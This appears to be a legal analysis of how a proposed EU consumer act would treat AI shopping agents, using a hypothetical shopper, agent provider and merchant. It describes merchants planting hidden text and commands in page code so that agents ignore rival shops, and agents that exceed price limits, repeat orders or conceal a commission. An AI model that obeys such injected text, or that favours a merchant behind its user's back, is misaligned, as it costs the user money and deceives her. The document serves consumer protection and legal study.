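The wording closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied since 2024 but has large gaps. Article 25 covers only online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and exempts small ones, so it doesn't apply to a shop like Ohrwerk that sells its own goods on its own site. Even on platforms, it excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers, and those include most tricks that get consumers to buy things.

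Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface. Ohrwerk is already barred from deceiving its customers, and authorities and courts have used the general rules of the 2005 directive against deceptive design. But they have had to fit each design into a provision on misleading or aggressive conduct. A rule written for interfaces would make enforcement easier.

Article 10 also comes with a blacklist, in a new Part III of Annex I, of designs that are unfair in all circumstances. Two days before the proposal was published, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported that the list had ten entries, and Dolejš gives the same number for the published version. Euronews says the act would ban fake notifications, as well as the misleading buttons and nagging that Fetchwell would have to avoid on its settings screen.

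Several of these designs work through a person's feelings or impatience. An agent that reads the page's code detects both buttons, whatever their colour, and does not become impatient when asked five times. The entries would still protect Marta when she shops by herself or changes her agent's settings. They would protect her less while the agent shops, because the designs most likely to mislead it may be quite different.

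An older rule handles one of those designs rather well. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a trader needs the consumer's express consent to any payment on top of the main price. If the trader infers consent from a preselected option that the consumer has to reject, the consumer can reclaim the extra payment. Marta could reclaim the €12 for the carrying case without arguing about whether her agent was deceived, confused or careless, because the rule depends only on what Ohrwerk did.

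### A false "last one in stock" notice

Suppose Ohrwerk advertises a pair of headphones as "last one in stock" while it has 400 pairs in its warehouse. Marta's agent reads the notice, stops comparing shops and orders the headphones without asking her, because she has switched confirmation off.

The notice is illegal under current law, and the European Commission says the relevant provisions would carry over into the new act. False information about a product's availability is misleading if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision she otherwise would not have. The existing blacklist also bans falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to force an immediate decision. Even if a merchant argued that this ban covers claims about time and not stock, the general provision on misleading information would still apply.

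An authority could win this case without mentioning agents, because people see the same notice and it is likely to hurry some of them into buying. Ohrwerk could not defend itself by arguing that a careful customer would have checked elsewhere. In a 2015 case about a Hungarian cable company, the EU's Court of Justice held that a false statement can be a misleading practice even if the trader made it to only one consumer and she could have found out the truth.

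So Marta's agent would benefit from a rule that protects people, because once the authority had ordered Ohrwerk to remove the notice, the agent would no longer read it either. *SusBench* suggests that this indirect protection could be quite broad, since preselection, confusing wording and hidden information work on both people and agents.

The indirect protection depends on people seeing the deception. Ohrwerk's server might detect agents and show the notice only to them. Anyone who opened the page in an ordinary browser, including an inspector, would find nothing wrong. The notice would still be false, but Ohrwerk could argue that it had never reached a consumer.

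The merchant could add that the notice didn't work. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a low-stock notice slightly reduced a product's odds of being chosen under ordinary instructions. This evidence would favour the merchant if a court judged the notice by its likely effect on software, although other agents might react differently. If the court judged it by its effect on people, the notice would probably be unlawful.

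Marta's confirmation setting matters too. If she had chosen to confirm every contract, her agent might have sent her the message "€139 at Ohrwerk, last pair in stock. Approve?" By approving, she would have acted on the false claim herself, and it should not matter that software relayed it. The legal difficulty arises when no person reads the claim before the agent places the order. Consumers who give their agents the most freedom would therefore have the least certain protection against deceptive merchants, which is hard to reconcile with the recital stating that they keep all their rights.

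### Text that only software reads

In a harder case, Ohrwerk's page code contains text that doesn't appear on the screen, claiming that the headphones won an independent test they never entered. Marta's agent accepts the claim and places the order.

The sentence would still fall under the 2005 directive even if it were hidden, because the directive covers any statement or other conduct by a trader that is directly connected with promoting or selling a product to consumers. Ohrwerk put the sentence there to sell headphones to people like Marta. The problem is that the average consumer cannot be misled by a sentence she cannot see.

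Blacklisted practices avoid much of this problem because nobody has to prove an effect. Traders may not display a quality mark without authorisation, and they may not commission false reviews to promote their products. The ban on false reviews seems to apply even if only an AI model reads them, because it describes what the trader does. It is less certain that the ban on unauthorised quality marks applies. Ohrwerk could argue that writing "certified" in a data field does not "display" a mark, though a court might reject that argument.

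Ohrwerk might instead use hidden text to tell the agent to ignore other shops. A command like this is neither true nor false, so a provision on misleading information fits it poorly. The provision on aggressive practices fits no better, because it deals with harassment, coercion and undue influence over a consumer. The word "manipulate" in Article 10 describes the conduct much more accurately, but the article still refers to manipulating "consumers", not agents.

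Article 10 also applies only where there is an online interface. The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including a website or part of one, which would cover hidden text in a web page. A product feed is harder to classify because it is a data file that Ohrwerk sends to others. If the new act used a similar definition, a false statement might breach Article 10 when an agent reads it on Ohrwerk's website but not when the same agent reads it in the feed.

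Article 29 may fill part of the gap. Sibony and colleagues list it as an outright ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the act's chapter on digital fairness. That chapter contains the rules on confirmation settings. Suppose Marta's agent must ask her before spending more than €100, and Ohrwerk uses hidden text to convince it that she has already agreed. Ohrwerk would have undermined a safeguard that Article 26 requires, even if no one had deceived her. The same reasoning might apply if Ohrwerk split a €139 order into two smaller ones to stay below her threshold.

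Ohrwerk could dispute this reading by arguing that Article 29 stops businesses from evading their own duties, and that the duty to ask Marta for confirmation belongs to Fetchwell, her agent's provider. If Marta had switched confirmation off, there would usually be no safeguard to undermine, so the false test result would raise no issue under Article 29, regardless of how many sales it led to.

### Is deceiving the agent deceiving its user?

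The best argument for protecting Marta is that Ohrwerk should not be able to charge her for the order and then tell an authority asking about the false test result that a machine made the decision. Ohrwerk can ask Marta for €139 only if her agent acted for her, which is a premise of the proposal, according to Legal 500.

German law already applies this reasoning to human helpers. Under the German Civil Code, if a representative concludes a contract because of a deception, the representative's state of mind counts, and the person represented can have the contract set aside. If a shop lied to Marta's brother to get him to buy headphones on her behalf, she could have the contract set aside even though she never heard the lie. This is only an analogy, because software is not a legal representative and has no state of mind in the usual sense, but it shows that the law can protect someone who was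 never personally deceived.

The existing test for unfairness might allow the same result. When a trader directs a practice at a particular group of consumers, the benchmark is the average member of that group. People who shop through agents could be such a group, and text that only agents can read is plainly directed at that group. The average member relies on her agent to read product pages, so text that corrupts what the agent reads distorts what she buys.

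The opposing argument rests on definitions. The 2005 directive defines a consumer as a natural person and a transactional decision as one "taken by a consumer". Under it, a practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. With confirmation switched off, Marta made no decision about Ohrwerk. She decided to delegate, perhaps months earlier, and the hidden sentence did not influence that decision.

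This also weakens the half of Article 10 that looks more promising. A ban on distorting consumers' "economic behaviour" could easily cover a purchase by an agent, because the money leaves Marta's account whether she or the agent buys. But if the old definition of distortion carries over, the ban would still depend on a person's ability to make an informed decision.

The "average consumer" standard is also hard to apply to agents. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, and the Court of Justice added in a 2024 case about an Italian lender that courts may take her cognitive biases into account. Nobody knows what an average agent is like. In Microsoft's simulation, one model resisted every tactic and another sent all its payments to the merchants that tried to hijack it, so it is unclear which a merchant should have in mind when writing a product page. Linklaters'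 *Custobots and consumer law* asks whether the tests of the "average consumer" and the "transactional decision", designed around human behaviour, would remain appropriate in markets where bots deal with each other.

Legislatures have faced this problem before in criminal law. Fraud in German law requires deceiving a human being, so parliament created a separate offence of computer fraud in 1986. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false representations submitted to a system or device, with or without human intervention. Both laws suggest that ordinary wording about deception doesn't obviously extend to machines.

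Their example is weaker than it looks, though, because courts may not stretch a criminal offence by analogy to convict someone, but they regularly interpret consumer law in light of its purpose. A court that wanted to protect Marta could find that the false test result distorted her economic behaviour through the tool she used. That seems the better reading for false statements, which would also be unlawful if shown to a person. It is less secure for commands and altered pictures, because they contain no false claim that a person could have believed. A merchant facing a fine could also fairly argue that the rule should have been clearer.

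Busch was more pessimistic before the proposal appeared. According to a July 2026 summary of Busch's work, EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but offers no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them. This is right if it means that no provision names agents as something to protect, but it goes too far as a prediction that merchants would win every case, since the false stock notice would be unlawful anyway.

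### Where an express answer could go

The proposal does not appear to settle explicitly whether the ban on misleading statements covers statements that only software reads. Both parts of Article 10, as quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, refer to consumers. The recital on consumers' rights comes closest, but it only preserves the rights Marta already has. If the ban never covered such statements, she has no right against them for the recital to preserve.

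Article 3(3) would be a good place to address this. Sibony and colleagues note that it clarifies the meaning of "transactional decision" by including the choice to continue using a service, so the drafters have already revisited a definition central to much of the argument. Parliament and the Council could add that a decision by an automated system on a consumer's behalf counts as the consumer's own. Ohrwerk's false test result would then be judged by whether it was likely to change the purchase, and the fact that no human read it would no longer be a defence.

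That sentence would leave the average agent undefined, so a court would still have to decide whether a merchant is responsible for misleading only the agents that are easiest to fool. Parliament and the Council could avoid the question by banning particular conduct, such as placing text or images in an offer that are hidden from people and meant to change what an agent buys. Such a ban would need an exception for legitimate machine-readable data, because product feeds and descriptions for screen readers also contain text that most customers never see. It would also depend heavily on proving the merchant's intent, which is often hard.

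The Commission might be able to add such a ban later by itself. Article 10(3) would let it extend or modify the list of deceptive designs through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. This would be quicker than amending the regulation, which is useful when manipulation methods change with each generation of models. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over how far the power goes, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature. Extending a list of designs that deceive consumers to cover those that deceive software would invite such a dispute.

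The power would also be limited to the digital part of the blacklist. Sibony and colleagues propose moving it from Articles 10 and 17 to Article 5 so that the Commission could update the whole list. Their argument is based on practices in physical shops, but the change would also help with agents. A false claim in a product feed may not count as interface design, so it would fit better among the general banned practices, which only Parliament and the Council could amend under the present text.

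## Who answers when a purchase goes wrong

Suppose Marta's agent pays €190 for a pair of headphones despite her €150 limit. Marta, the merchant Ohrwerk, the agent provider Fetchwell or a business that handled the payment could have to bear the extra €40. The proposed act would settle who bears it in only a few situations. In the others, national contract law and several existing EU laws would determine this.

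### What the proposal settles

As Legal 500 describes them, Articles 26 and 27 do not appear to contain a rule on attribution or on how to divide a loss between the businesses and the consumer. This may be because, according to the European Commission's memorandum, the act would deal with fairness in contracts only where the problem is a commercial practice. National law would still determine whether a contract exists and whether a mistake can undo it.

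Scannell and Casey, writing for Legal 500, nevertheless read the text as assuming that an agent acting on a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer. The definition of an automated system supports their reading, because it refers to software whose decisions have legal effects for its user. If an agent's order could never bind Marta, its decisions would have no such effects and Article 26 would have almost nothing to regulate.

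But the premise applies only when the agent follows instructions, and disputes are most likely when it disregards them.

The proposal offers one route to compensation. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 5(4)(c) ties breaches of the digital fairness chapter to the remedies for unfair commercial practices. Since May 2022, those remedies have included compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract, on conditions set by each member state. If these remedies carry over, Marta could claim from Fetchwell if its agent bought something without asking her, even though she had chosen to confirm every purchase. She could not use this route if the agent had permission to buy alone and bought the wrong thing, because a mistake alone breaches none of the duties in Article 26.

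### Whose act is the order?

Marta lives in Lisbon, so under EU rules Portuguese law generally governs her contract if Ohrwerk targets Portuguese consumers. A clause choosing German law cannot take away the mandatory protection Portuguese law gives her.

Portugal's 2004 e-commerce law has an article on contracts that computers conclude without human intervention. The ordinary contract rules apply to these contracts, except where they assume that a person acted. A programming error counts as a mistake in forming the intention to buy, a malfunction as a mistake in expressing it, and a garbled message as a mistake in transmission. The other party cannot oppose a challenge to the contract if it should have noticed the error.

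Courts elsewhere have had to work from general principles. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2012, in a case about an airline's booking system, that the person using a computer to communicate, not the computer, makes the declaration. On this view, Marta's agent is a tool, and its orders bind her unless the rules on mistake release her.

A court could instead compare the agent to a human representative. Under Portuguese and German law, a representative who exceeds their authority generally does not bind the person they represent, unless that person later approves the deal or gave the other side reason to believe the representative had authority. This result would help Marta but hurt Ohrwerk, which would have shipped headphones without any way to check the limits on the agent's authority and could not sue the software.

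The tool view is easier for merchants to accept, and it has respectable support. Principle 3 of the European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022) attributes an automated decision to the "operator". The institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model laws, uses that word for whoever decides to use the software for a particular purpose. That definition seems to fit Marta better than Fetchwell, although the principles suit a bank or an insurer better than a consumer buying headphones. Busch counts the lack of clear EU rules on the validity of such contracts among the most urgent gaps in consumer law.

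### Five laws outside the act

| Law | Who would have to pay | Status in early December 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of withdrawal | Ohrwerk | In force, and would survive the act | Excludes dated bookings and some goods |
| National rules on mistake and authority | Ohrwerk | In force, with differences between countries | Often depends on what the merchant could notice |
| Digital Content Directive | Fetchwell | Has applied since January 2022 | Leaves most compensation to national law |
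| Second Payment Services Directive | The bank that issued Marta's card | In force; its agreed replacement does not apply yet | Covers unauthorised payments, not bad purchases |
| New Product Liability Directive | Fetchwell or another manufacturer | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Excludes purely financial loss |

The Product Liability Directive helps Marta least. It expressly treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being at fault. But it compensates people only for injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of private data, so it doesn't cover a €40 overpayment. Marta could rely on it if an attacker hijacked her agent and made it delete her family photos, or if the agent ordered a power supply with the wrong voltage, which set fire to her desk.

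The Commission also proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault in some claims about AI, but abandoned it in 2025. As a result, people with purely financial losses have to rely mainly on contract law.

### The agent pays €190

Ohrwerk received a normal order for €190, with no sign that the buyer had set a limit, so the contract probably binds Marta. Portuguese law generally lets someone challenge a mistaken declaration only if the other party knew, or should have known, how much the mistaken point mattered to the person who made it. The outcome could be different if the agent had sent Ohrwerk a signed mandate with a €150 ceiling, because the shop's system would then have accepted €190 despite being able to check the limit.

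German law is more favourable to the person who made the mistake. They can undo the contract even if nobody else could have noticed the error, but must compensate the other party for relying on the contract. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice applied this rule in favour of an online shop whose software had changed a laptop's price from €2,650 to €245. The same reasoning might help a consumer whose agent chose a suitable product but then sent the wrong figure.

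The reasoning is weaker if the agent stopped applying the limit while it was choosing. It then ordered exactly what it had selected, and German law doesn't usually excuse an error in the thinking behind a declaration. The Portuguese categories also fit poorly, because a language model that stops applying an instruction may have no faulty line of code and no broken part.

The right to withdraw from a purchase usually makes this debate unnecessary. Marta sends the headphones back within 14 days and recovers the €190. If return postage costs €6, she loses only that amount.

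She could try to recover the €6 from Fetchwell. The Digital Content Directive requires a digital service to match its contract and work as consumers can reasonably expect, and an agent that accepts a price limit and then exceeds it hardly meets that standard. The directive would entitle her to have the service fixed and, if that fails, to get a lower price or end the contract. It also covers services that consumers pay for with personal data, so it applies to many free shopping agents. But a price reduction is worth nothing on a free agent and very little on a subscription of €5 a month. To recover the postage itself, she would have to rely on national rules on damages.

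If Marta cannot return the headphones, even the size of her loss is debatable. She spent €40 more than she wanted, but if other shops charge €190 for the same pair, Fetchwell can argue that she received her money's worth. Her clear limit at least helps her show that the agent did something wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than they expected. That agent has not broken a limit, so the user would have to argue about what "good" meant.

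Whether Marta authorised the payment is a separate question. Under EU payment law, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the way agreed with their bank. Paylark collects money for Ohrwerk in this example, so Marta would claim from the bank that issued her card. The bank would answer that it received correct card details and a valid authentication, and that it knew nothing of a limit stored in Fetchwell's software. Marta would have a much stronger claim if her bank had issued the agent a payment token that worked only up to €150. A charge of €190 would then lack her consent, and the bank would normally have to refund it by the end of the next business day.

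Even that refund might not end the matter. If the sales contract binds her, she still owes Ohrwerk the price.

### The agent orders three pairs

This time the agent places an order at €139, gets no reply for ten seconds, and sends it twice more. Ohrwerk delivers three pairs and collects €417. Each order is under the €150 limit, so a price ceiling would not have prevented the mistake.

Ohrwerk could have noticed the error, because three identical orders from one customer within half a minute look like a technical fault, and a simple filter can catch them. Under the Portuguese law of 2004, Ohrwerk cannot hold Marta to the two extra contracts if it should have spotted the error. A single order for three pairs would be much harder to challenge, because people buy headphones as presents. If the single order were for thirty pairs, Ohrwerk would again have little excuse for missing the error.

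It also matters whose system caused the error. If the agent sent one order and Ohrwerk's system turned it into three, Marta never ordered the other two pairs. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, consumers don't have to pay for goods they didn't order, and her silence would not count as consent. She would need to know what each system sent, which is a practical reason for the logs that Busch has called for.

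If there are three contracts, Marta can withdraw from two and keep one pair. Her right to return two pairs from a single order for three is less certain, because the directive gives a right to withdraw from a contract and does not mention withdrawing from part of one. Many shops accept partial returns anyway.

She should leave the extra boxes sealed. Under the directive, consumers lose the right to return sealed goods that are unsuitable for return on hygiene grounds once they open them, and a shop might invoke this exception for earbuds. The EU's Court of Justice read the exception narrowly in 2019, when it held that a customer could return a mattress after removing its protective film because the seller could clean it. The same reasoning might well apply to earbuds, but a shop could contest that.

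Meanwhile, €278 is missing from her account. Ohrwerk has 14 days to refund her after she withdraws from the contract, and may hold the money until it receives the goods or proof that she has sent them. Any overdraft interest is a further loss, which she would have to claim from Fetchwell unless Ohrwerk was also at fault.

The Digital Content Directive makes that claim easier to prove. For a service that runs continuously, the provider has to show that it worked properly during the contract. Marta would have to cooperate, for example by letting Fetchwell examine her settings, but she wouldn't have to explain why a language model sent the same order three times.

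A warning in Fetchwell's terms that "the agent can make mistakes" would be a weak defence. A provider may offer lower quality than consumers can reasonably expect only if it tells them specifically what is missing and they accept this expressly and separately. Fetchwell could better argue that no agent is perfect and that people can expect only what comparable agents deliver. If every agent on the market duplicates one order in 10,000, a court would have to decide whether a normal error rate excuses an individual error. It probably shouldn't excuse one where the remedy is a few euros of postage, since Fetchwell, unlike Marta, can predict that cost.

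### A false claim wins the sale

Suppose Ohrwerk falsely claims that its headphones won an independent test, and Marta's agent buys them for €139 because of that claim. The contract exists whether or not deceiving an agent is an unfair practice. In a 2012 case about a Slovak loan, the Court of Justice held that a finding of unfairness has no direct effect on whether a contract is valid.

During the first 14 days, Marta can withdraw from the purchase without proving anything about the test. If she learns the truth two months later, she could seek compensation for an unfair practice. She could also rely on the Sale of Goods Directive, which has applied since 2022 and doesn't require her to show that anyone was deceived.

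Under that directive, goods must have the qualities a consumer can reasonably expect, and the seller's public statements help determine what those are. A statement does not bind the seller if the seller shows that it could not have influenced the decision to buy. Ohrwerk would struggle to show this about a sentence it had written for shopping agents. It could plausibly argue that text hidden in a page's code is not a public statement, or that winning a test is not a quality of the headphones if they sound good. A false "last one in stock" notice would fall outside the rule because it concerns the shop's supply, not the product.

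If Marta won, she could get a lower price or, unless the defect was minor, end the contract. Ohrwerk would then bear the loss, as it should. The case is harder if the shop has disappeared with her money.

She might then seek a remedy from Fetchwell. Consumers can reasonably expect a digital service to be secure. An agent probably falls short of that standard if it follows a well-known hidden command a year after researchers published it, but it may not if it acts on a plausible lie that could also have fooled a careful person. In that case, Marta would bear the loss unless it was covered by chargeback, her card network's private rules for disputed payments.

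Payment law instead distinguishes between authorised and unauthorised payments. A payment is still likely to count as authorised if a false claim persuades the agent to buy headphones, but Marta can argue that she never consented if a hidden command makes it transfer €139 to a stranger. Busch asks whether the existing rules on unauthorised payments protect people well enough. A bank can refuse to cover the loss if a customer was grossly negligent, and it might argue that giving card credentials to an AI agent was gross negligence. But if the bank never asked for strong authentication, such as a fingerprint together with a registered phone, Marta would generally bear no loss from an unauthorised payment unless she had acted fraudulently.

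### The agent hides a commission

In the last case, Marta's agent buys headphones from Ohrwerk for €140 without disclosing Fetchwell's €7 commission, and passes over Klangbude, which sells the same pair for €125. The order matches her instructions, so the contract binds her. Ohrwerk owes her no compensation if the headphones are fine, unless perhaps it helped to conceal the commission. She could still withdraw within 14 days and buy from Klangbude, but few people discover a secret commission that quickly.

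Marta's main claim is against Fetchwell. Under the proposed act, the missing notice would breach Article 26(4)(b). She would then have to show what the breach cost her, and €15 is the obvious figure. Fetchwell would reply that a correct notice need not have mentioned Klangbude, so she would have approved Ohrwerk's offer anyway. Marta would say that a notice about a commission would have made her check other shops, but nobody can prove whether she would have done so at eleven at night.

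A duty to hand over secret payments would avoid this problem, because Marta would claim the €7 Fetchwell received instead of the €15 she lost. German law imposes such a duty on people who manage someone else's affairs, and courts have applied it to secret commissions. Fetchwell would argue that it only supplies software and does not manage Marta's affairs.

A similar argument succeeded in the UK Supreme Court in August 2025. Car dealers had arranged loans for their customers and taken commissions from the lenders. The court held that the dealers owed the customers no duty of loyalty, because they were plainly sellers with their own interests. One customer still won under a statute on unfair credit relationships. The lender had paid the dealer a commission of about a quarter of the sum the customer borrowed, and the court ordered the lender to pay the customer the amount of the commission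 with interest. Courts in the EU need not follow the judgment, and a shopping agent claims to act for its user in a way that a car dealer doesn't. Still, the case is a good argument for a specific rule like Article 26(4)(b), since a general duty of loyalty may not apply when people need it.

### Model rules and official guidance

The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* go further than the proposal. They cover the design of assistants, their supply to consumers, the contracts that assistants conclude, and suppliers' liability to third parties. The principles and rules, which Busch co-wrote, are a non-binding model for legislatures.

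The rules treat Marta's purchase as two contracts, one with Fetchwell for the agent and one with Ohrwerk for the headphones. This is useful because a faulty agent and faulty headphones call for different remedies against different businesses. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 also limits attribution, so a consumer would not have to accept everything their assistant did as their own act.

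The UN's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting shows how such a limit can work. The other party to a contract cannot rely on an automated action if it knew, or should have known, that the user could not reasonably have expected that action. Under this test, Marta would not be bound by an order for thirty pairs, but she would probably still be bound by the €190 order, because Ohrwerk had no reason to suspect a mistake. Busch reports that a Commission expert group is drafting model contract terms for AI contracting that will draw on the UN text.

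A rule on liability to third parties could help Ohrwerk too. If a fault in Fetchwell's software leads to an order for thirty pairs and Marta gets out of it, Ohrwerk has still paid to pack, ship and restock them, and it has no contract with Fetchwell.

The Commission, BEUC and the retail association EuroCommerce each had an observer on the institute's project, so the Commission knew that model rules on attribution and supplier liability were available. Its proposal resembles those rules in requiring disclosure of conflicts of interest, but does not appear to adopt the rest of the liability scheme. A likely reason is that contract law differs between countries and governments are reluctant to give up control of it.

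In a 2026 paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, Busch finds little specific guidance in EU consumer law on how to divide the risk between consumer, agent provider and merchant, but does not say who should pay. Busch expects cybersecurity and product safety law to matter as well, and recommends first clarifying how existing law applies, perhaps through Commission guidance, then writing more detailed rules once it is clear which technical standards will prevail. Waiting for standards is sensible for rules on order buttons and data fields, but less convincing for rules on losses, because who should pay for a €190 order does not depend on the protocol used to place it.

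The UK's Competition and Markets Authority took a firmer line in its March 2026 guidance, but on a different question. According to Linklaters, the authority starts from the principle that consumer law applies whether a person makes a decision directly or delegates it to a bot. KPMG, the consultancy, adds that a business remains responsible even if it obtained its AI agent from another company. Under that approach, Fetchwell could not blame the laboratory whose model it rents. Davey and Derkacz, of the law firm Cripps, note that the guidance has no statutory force, but they read it as a warning that the authority will not accept an agent's autonomy or technical complexity as mitigating factors.

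Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the guidance as advice on how businesses can use agents while complying with consumer law. Much of it therefore concerns agents that answer customers' questions or process refunds on a company's behalf. The guidance would help Marta against Ohrwerk if the shop's own chatbot invented the test result, or against Fetchwell if Fetchwell misled her about a commission. It does not settle whether she owes Ohrwerk €190. CMS's *AI shopping agents*, which seems to predate the guidance, called the application of UK consumer law to shopping agents "uncertain and untested", which is still a fair description of the law on attribution.

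### Should the provider bear the loss?

The best reason to make Fetchwell pay is that it can reduce the errors. It chooses the model, tests the agent and sees the agent's mistakes across all its customers, whereas Marta sees only those in her own orders and Ohrwerk sees an order that looks normal. Fetchwell can also spread the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that one order in 1,000 goes wrong and leaves an average loss of €30 that nobody refunds. Someone who places 200 orders a year would face one such loss about every five years. Covering these losses would cost Fetchwell an average of €6 a year for that customer, or 50 cents a month.

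Busch warns that without clear liability rules, consumers have little reason to trust an agent with their purchases and companies have little incentive to offer one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the US Senate bill on agents, S. 5051, also does not decide who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

Providers have good arguments against a broad rule. Many bad purchases begin with a vague request, and a customer who regrets buying orange headphones could claim the agent misunderstood. Fetchwell doesn't write merchants' product pages, and if it always compensated people for merchants' lies, dishonest shops would have less to fear from their customers. A small provider could lose a year's revenue on one mistaken €5,000 holiday. It might then make its agent ask about every purchase, and Marta would lose much of the convenience she wanted.

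These objections are much weaker when an agent breaks a limit that its user has clearly set. Fetchwell can check a price or quantity with a few lines of code before it sends an order, without judging what counts as a good hotel. A rule requiring providers to refund whatever a consumer could not recover after such a breach would cover the €190 order and, if Marta had asked for one pair, the order for three. It would not cover the orange headphones. Such breaches would also be fairly easy to prove, because Article 26 would already require Fetchwell to give Marta a lasting record of her confirmation setting, and Parliament and the Council could extend that record to the limits in each request.

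Merchants' lies need a different rule, since Fetchwell cannot prevent them with a price check. Ohrwerk should pay for a false test result, and Fetchwell should pay only if its agent lacked protection that a competent provider would have built in. If the shop has vanished and the agent was reasonably secure, this rule would not help Marta. Her best hope would be a chargeback, as it would be for someone who had believed the lie in person and paid by card.

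## How the rules would be enforced and adopted

Suppose Fetchwell stops telling users about commissions. In one year its agent places 100,000 orders with Ohrwerk for people in Portugal and Spain, and Fetchwell earns €7 on each, or €700,000 in total. If every buyer overpaid by €15, few would sue even if they found out. Enforcement of Article 26 would therefore depend largely on authorities and consumer organisations.

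### From a suspicion to a case

A shopper can't detect a hidden commission from the delivered product. Klangbude might be the first to suspect one, because it keeps losing agent orders despite its lower price. A Fetchwell employee could also report the practice, and the EU's whistleblower directive, which covers consumer law, would protect that person from retaliation.

Authorities can also investigate for themselves. A 2017 regulation on consumer protection cooperation (CPC) gives them minimum powers in cross-border cases, including test purchases under a false identity, inspections and demands for documents. An inspector could install the agent, switch confirmation off and check whether it still stops before buying from Ohrwerk. If it doesn't, the authority could then demand the contract between the two companies. If the contract provides for the commission, Article 5(4)(c) would make the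 breach an unfair practice without further proof.

National authorities would handle most cases. In Germany, though, competitors and consumer associations usually enforce these rules in the civil courts, so Klangbude could sue Fetchwell directly.

The Commission can currently only coordinate national authorities, according to Xinhua, but under the proposal it could take over the largest cases. Article 30(4) would let it investigate and enforce against "widespread infringements with a Union dimension", using powers from a new CPC regulation, COM(2026) 1120, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. In the 2017 regulation, that phrase means infringements that harm consumers in at least two thirds of the member states, with at least two thirds of the EU's population between them. If the new text keeps that threshold, Fetchwell's conduct in two countries would fall far below it, and the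 Commission could act only against agents sold across most of the EU.

### How large the fines could be

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, fines would have two ceilings. Under Article 35(6), the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In cross-border cases that national authorities handle together, each country's maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if no turnover figures are available. The national ceiling is the same as today's.

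Suppose Fetchwell has a worldwide turnover of €50 million, including €10 million from Portugal and Spain. The Commission could fine it up to €3 million. The maximum national fine could be as low as €400,000, which is less than the €700,000 Fetchwell made from the hidden commissions. Countries may set higher maximums, and a country that didn't would need another way to take away the profit.

The €2 million alternative gives small companies a reason to disclose their turnover. Four percent of turnover reaches €2 million only when turnover in the affected countries is €50 million, so Fetchwell could face a much higher maximum fine if it withheld its accounts.

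Actual fines may be well below these limits. The 2005 directive lists factors for authorities to consider, such as the seriousness and duration of the infringement, the company's gain and any earlier violations. In cases confined to one country, the directive leaves the amount to national law.

### Getting money back

Fines go to public funds, so Marta would have to recover her €15 separately. In Portugal, she can take a consumer dispute worth up to €5,000 to an arbitration centre, and the business cannot refuse to take part. If Fetchwell is based in another EU country, she can use the European Small Claims Procedure, which has the same limit and is conducted mostly in writing. Both cost much less than an ordinary lawsuit, but the paperwork would still take her an evening.

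A collective action suits this loss better. Since June 2023, an EU directive on representative actions has allowed approved organisations to sue to stop an illegal practice and to seek compensation. It applies only to breaches of the EU laws on its list, which includes the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The European Commission says references to that directive in other EU laws would count as references to the new act. An organisation could therefore sue over Article 26 without any change to the list.

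For 100,000 buyers, €15 each comes to €1.5 million, enough to justify a lawsuit. Who would benefit depends on where the buyers live. Portugal's traditional form of collective action includes everyone affected unless they opt out, while German law requires people to sign up. The EU directive requires people who live outside the country of the court to opt in. An action in Lisbon could therefore include Marta automatically but not a buyer in Madrid. The organisation bringing the case would also have the same difficulty as Marta in proving what a notice would have changed.

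Before the proposal appeared, the Irish law firm A&L Goodbody reported that class actions were increasing across the EU and that the authorities' network was conducting more cross-border investigations every year.

### Proving why the agent chose a product

Fetchwell holds most of the evidence that an authority or consumer would need.

| What someone has to prove | Useful records | Who has them |
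|---|---|---|
| The agent ignored Marta's confirmation setting | Her setting, her approvals and the time of the order | Fetchwell, partly Marta |
| The agent hid a commission | The contract, the payments and the notices shown | Fetchwell, partly Ohrwerk |
| The agent favoured Ohrwerk | The offers it found, its instructions and the model version | Fetchwell |
| Ohrwerk misled the agent | The page or feed as the agent received it | Fetchwell, partly Ohrwerk |

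Marta would have her own lasting record of her setting, but neither Dolejš nor Legal 500 describes a duty to keep a log of how the agent chose a product, as Busch had asked for. Without that duty, an authority could demand any records Fetchwell still had, but Fetchwell could lawfully have deleted the list of offers the next morning.

Existing law fills some of the gap. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, Marta can request a copy of the personal data Fetchwell holds about her, which would probably include her order history. In a representative action, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to log events automatically, but ordinary shopping agents are not in that category.

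The burden of proof matters as much as the records. The Consumer Rights Directive requires traders to prove that they gave consumers the mandatory information. A similar rule for Article 26 would make Fetchwell prove that it had shown the notice, and a company that kept no records would lose the dispute. DECO made a general request in 2025 for burden-of-proof rules that fit digital markets. The case for such a rule is particularly good here because Fetchwell can check in seconds whether it showed the notice, while Marta may never be able to find out.

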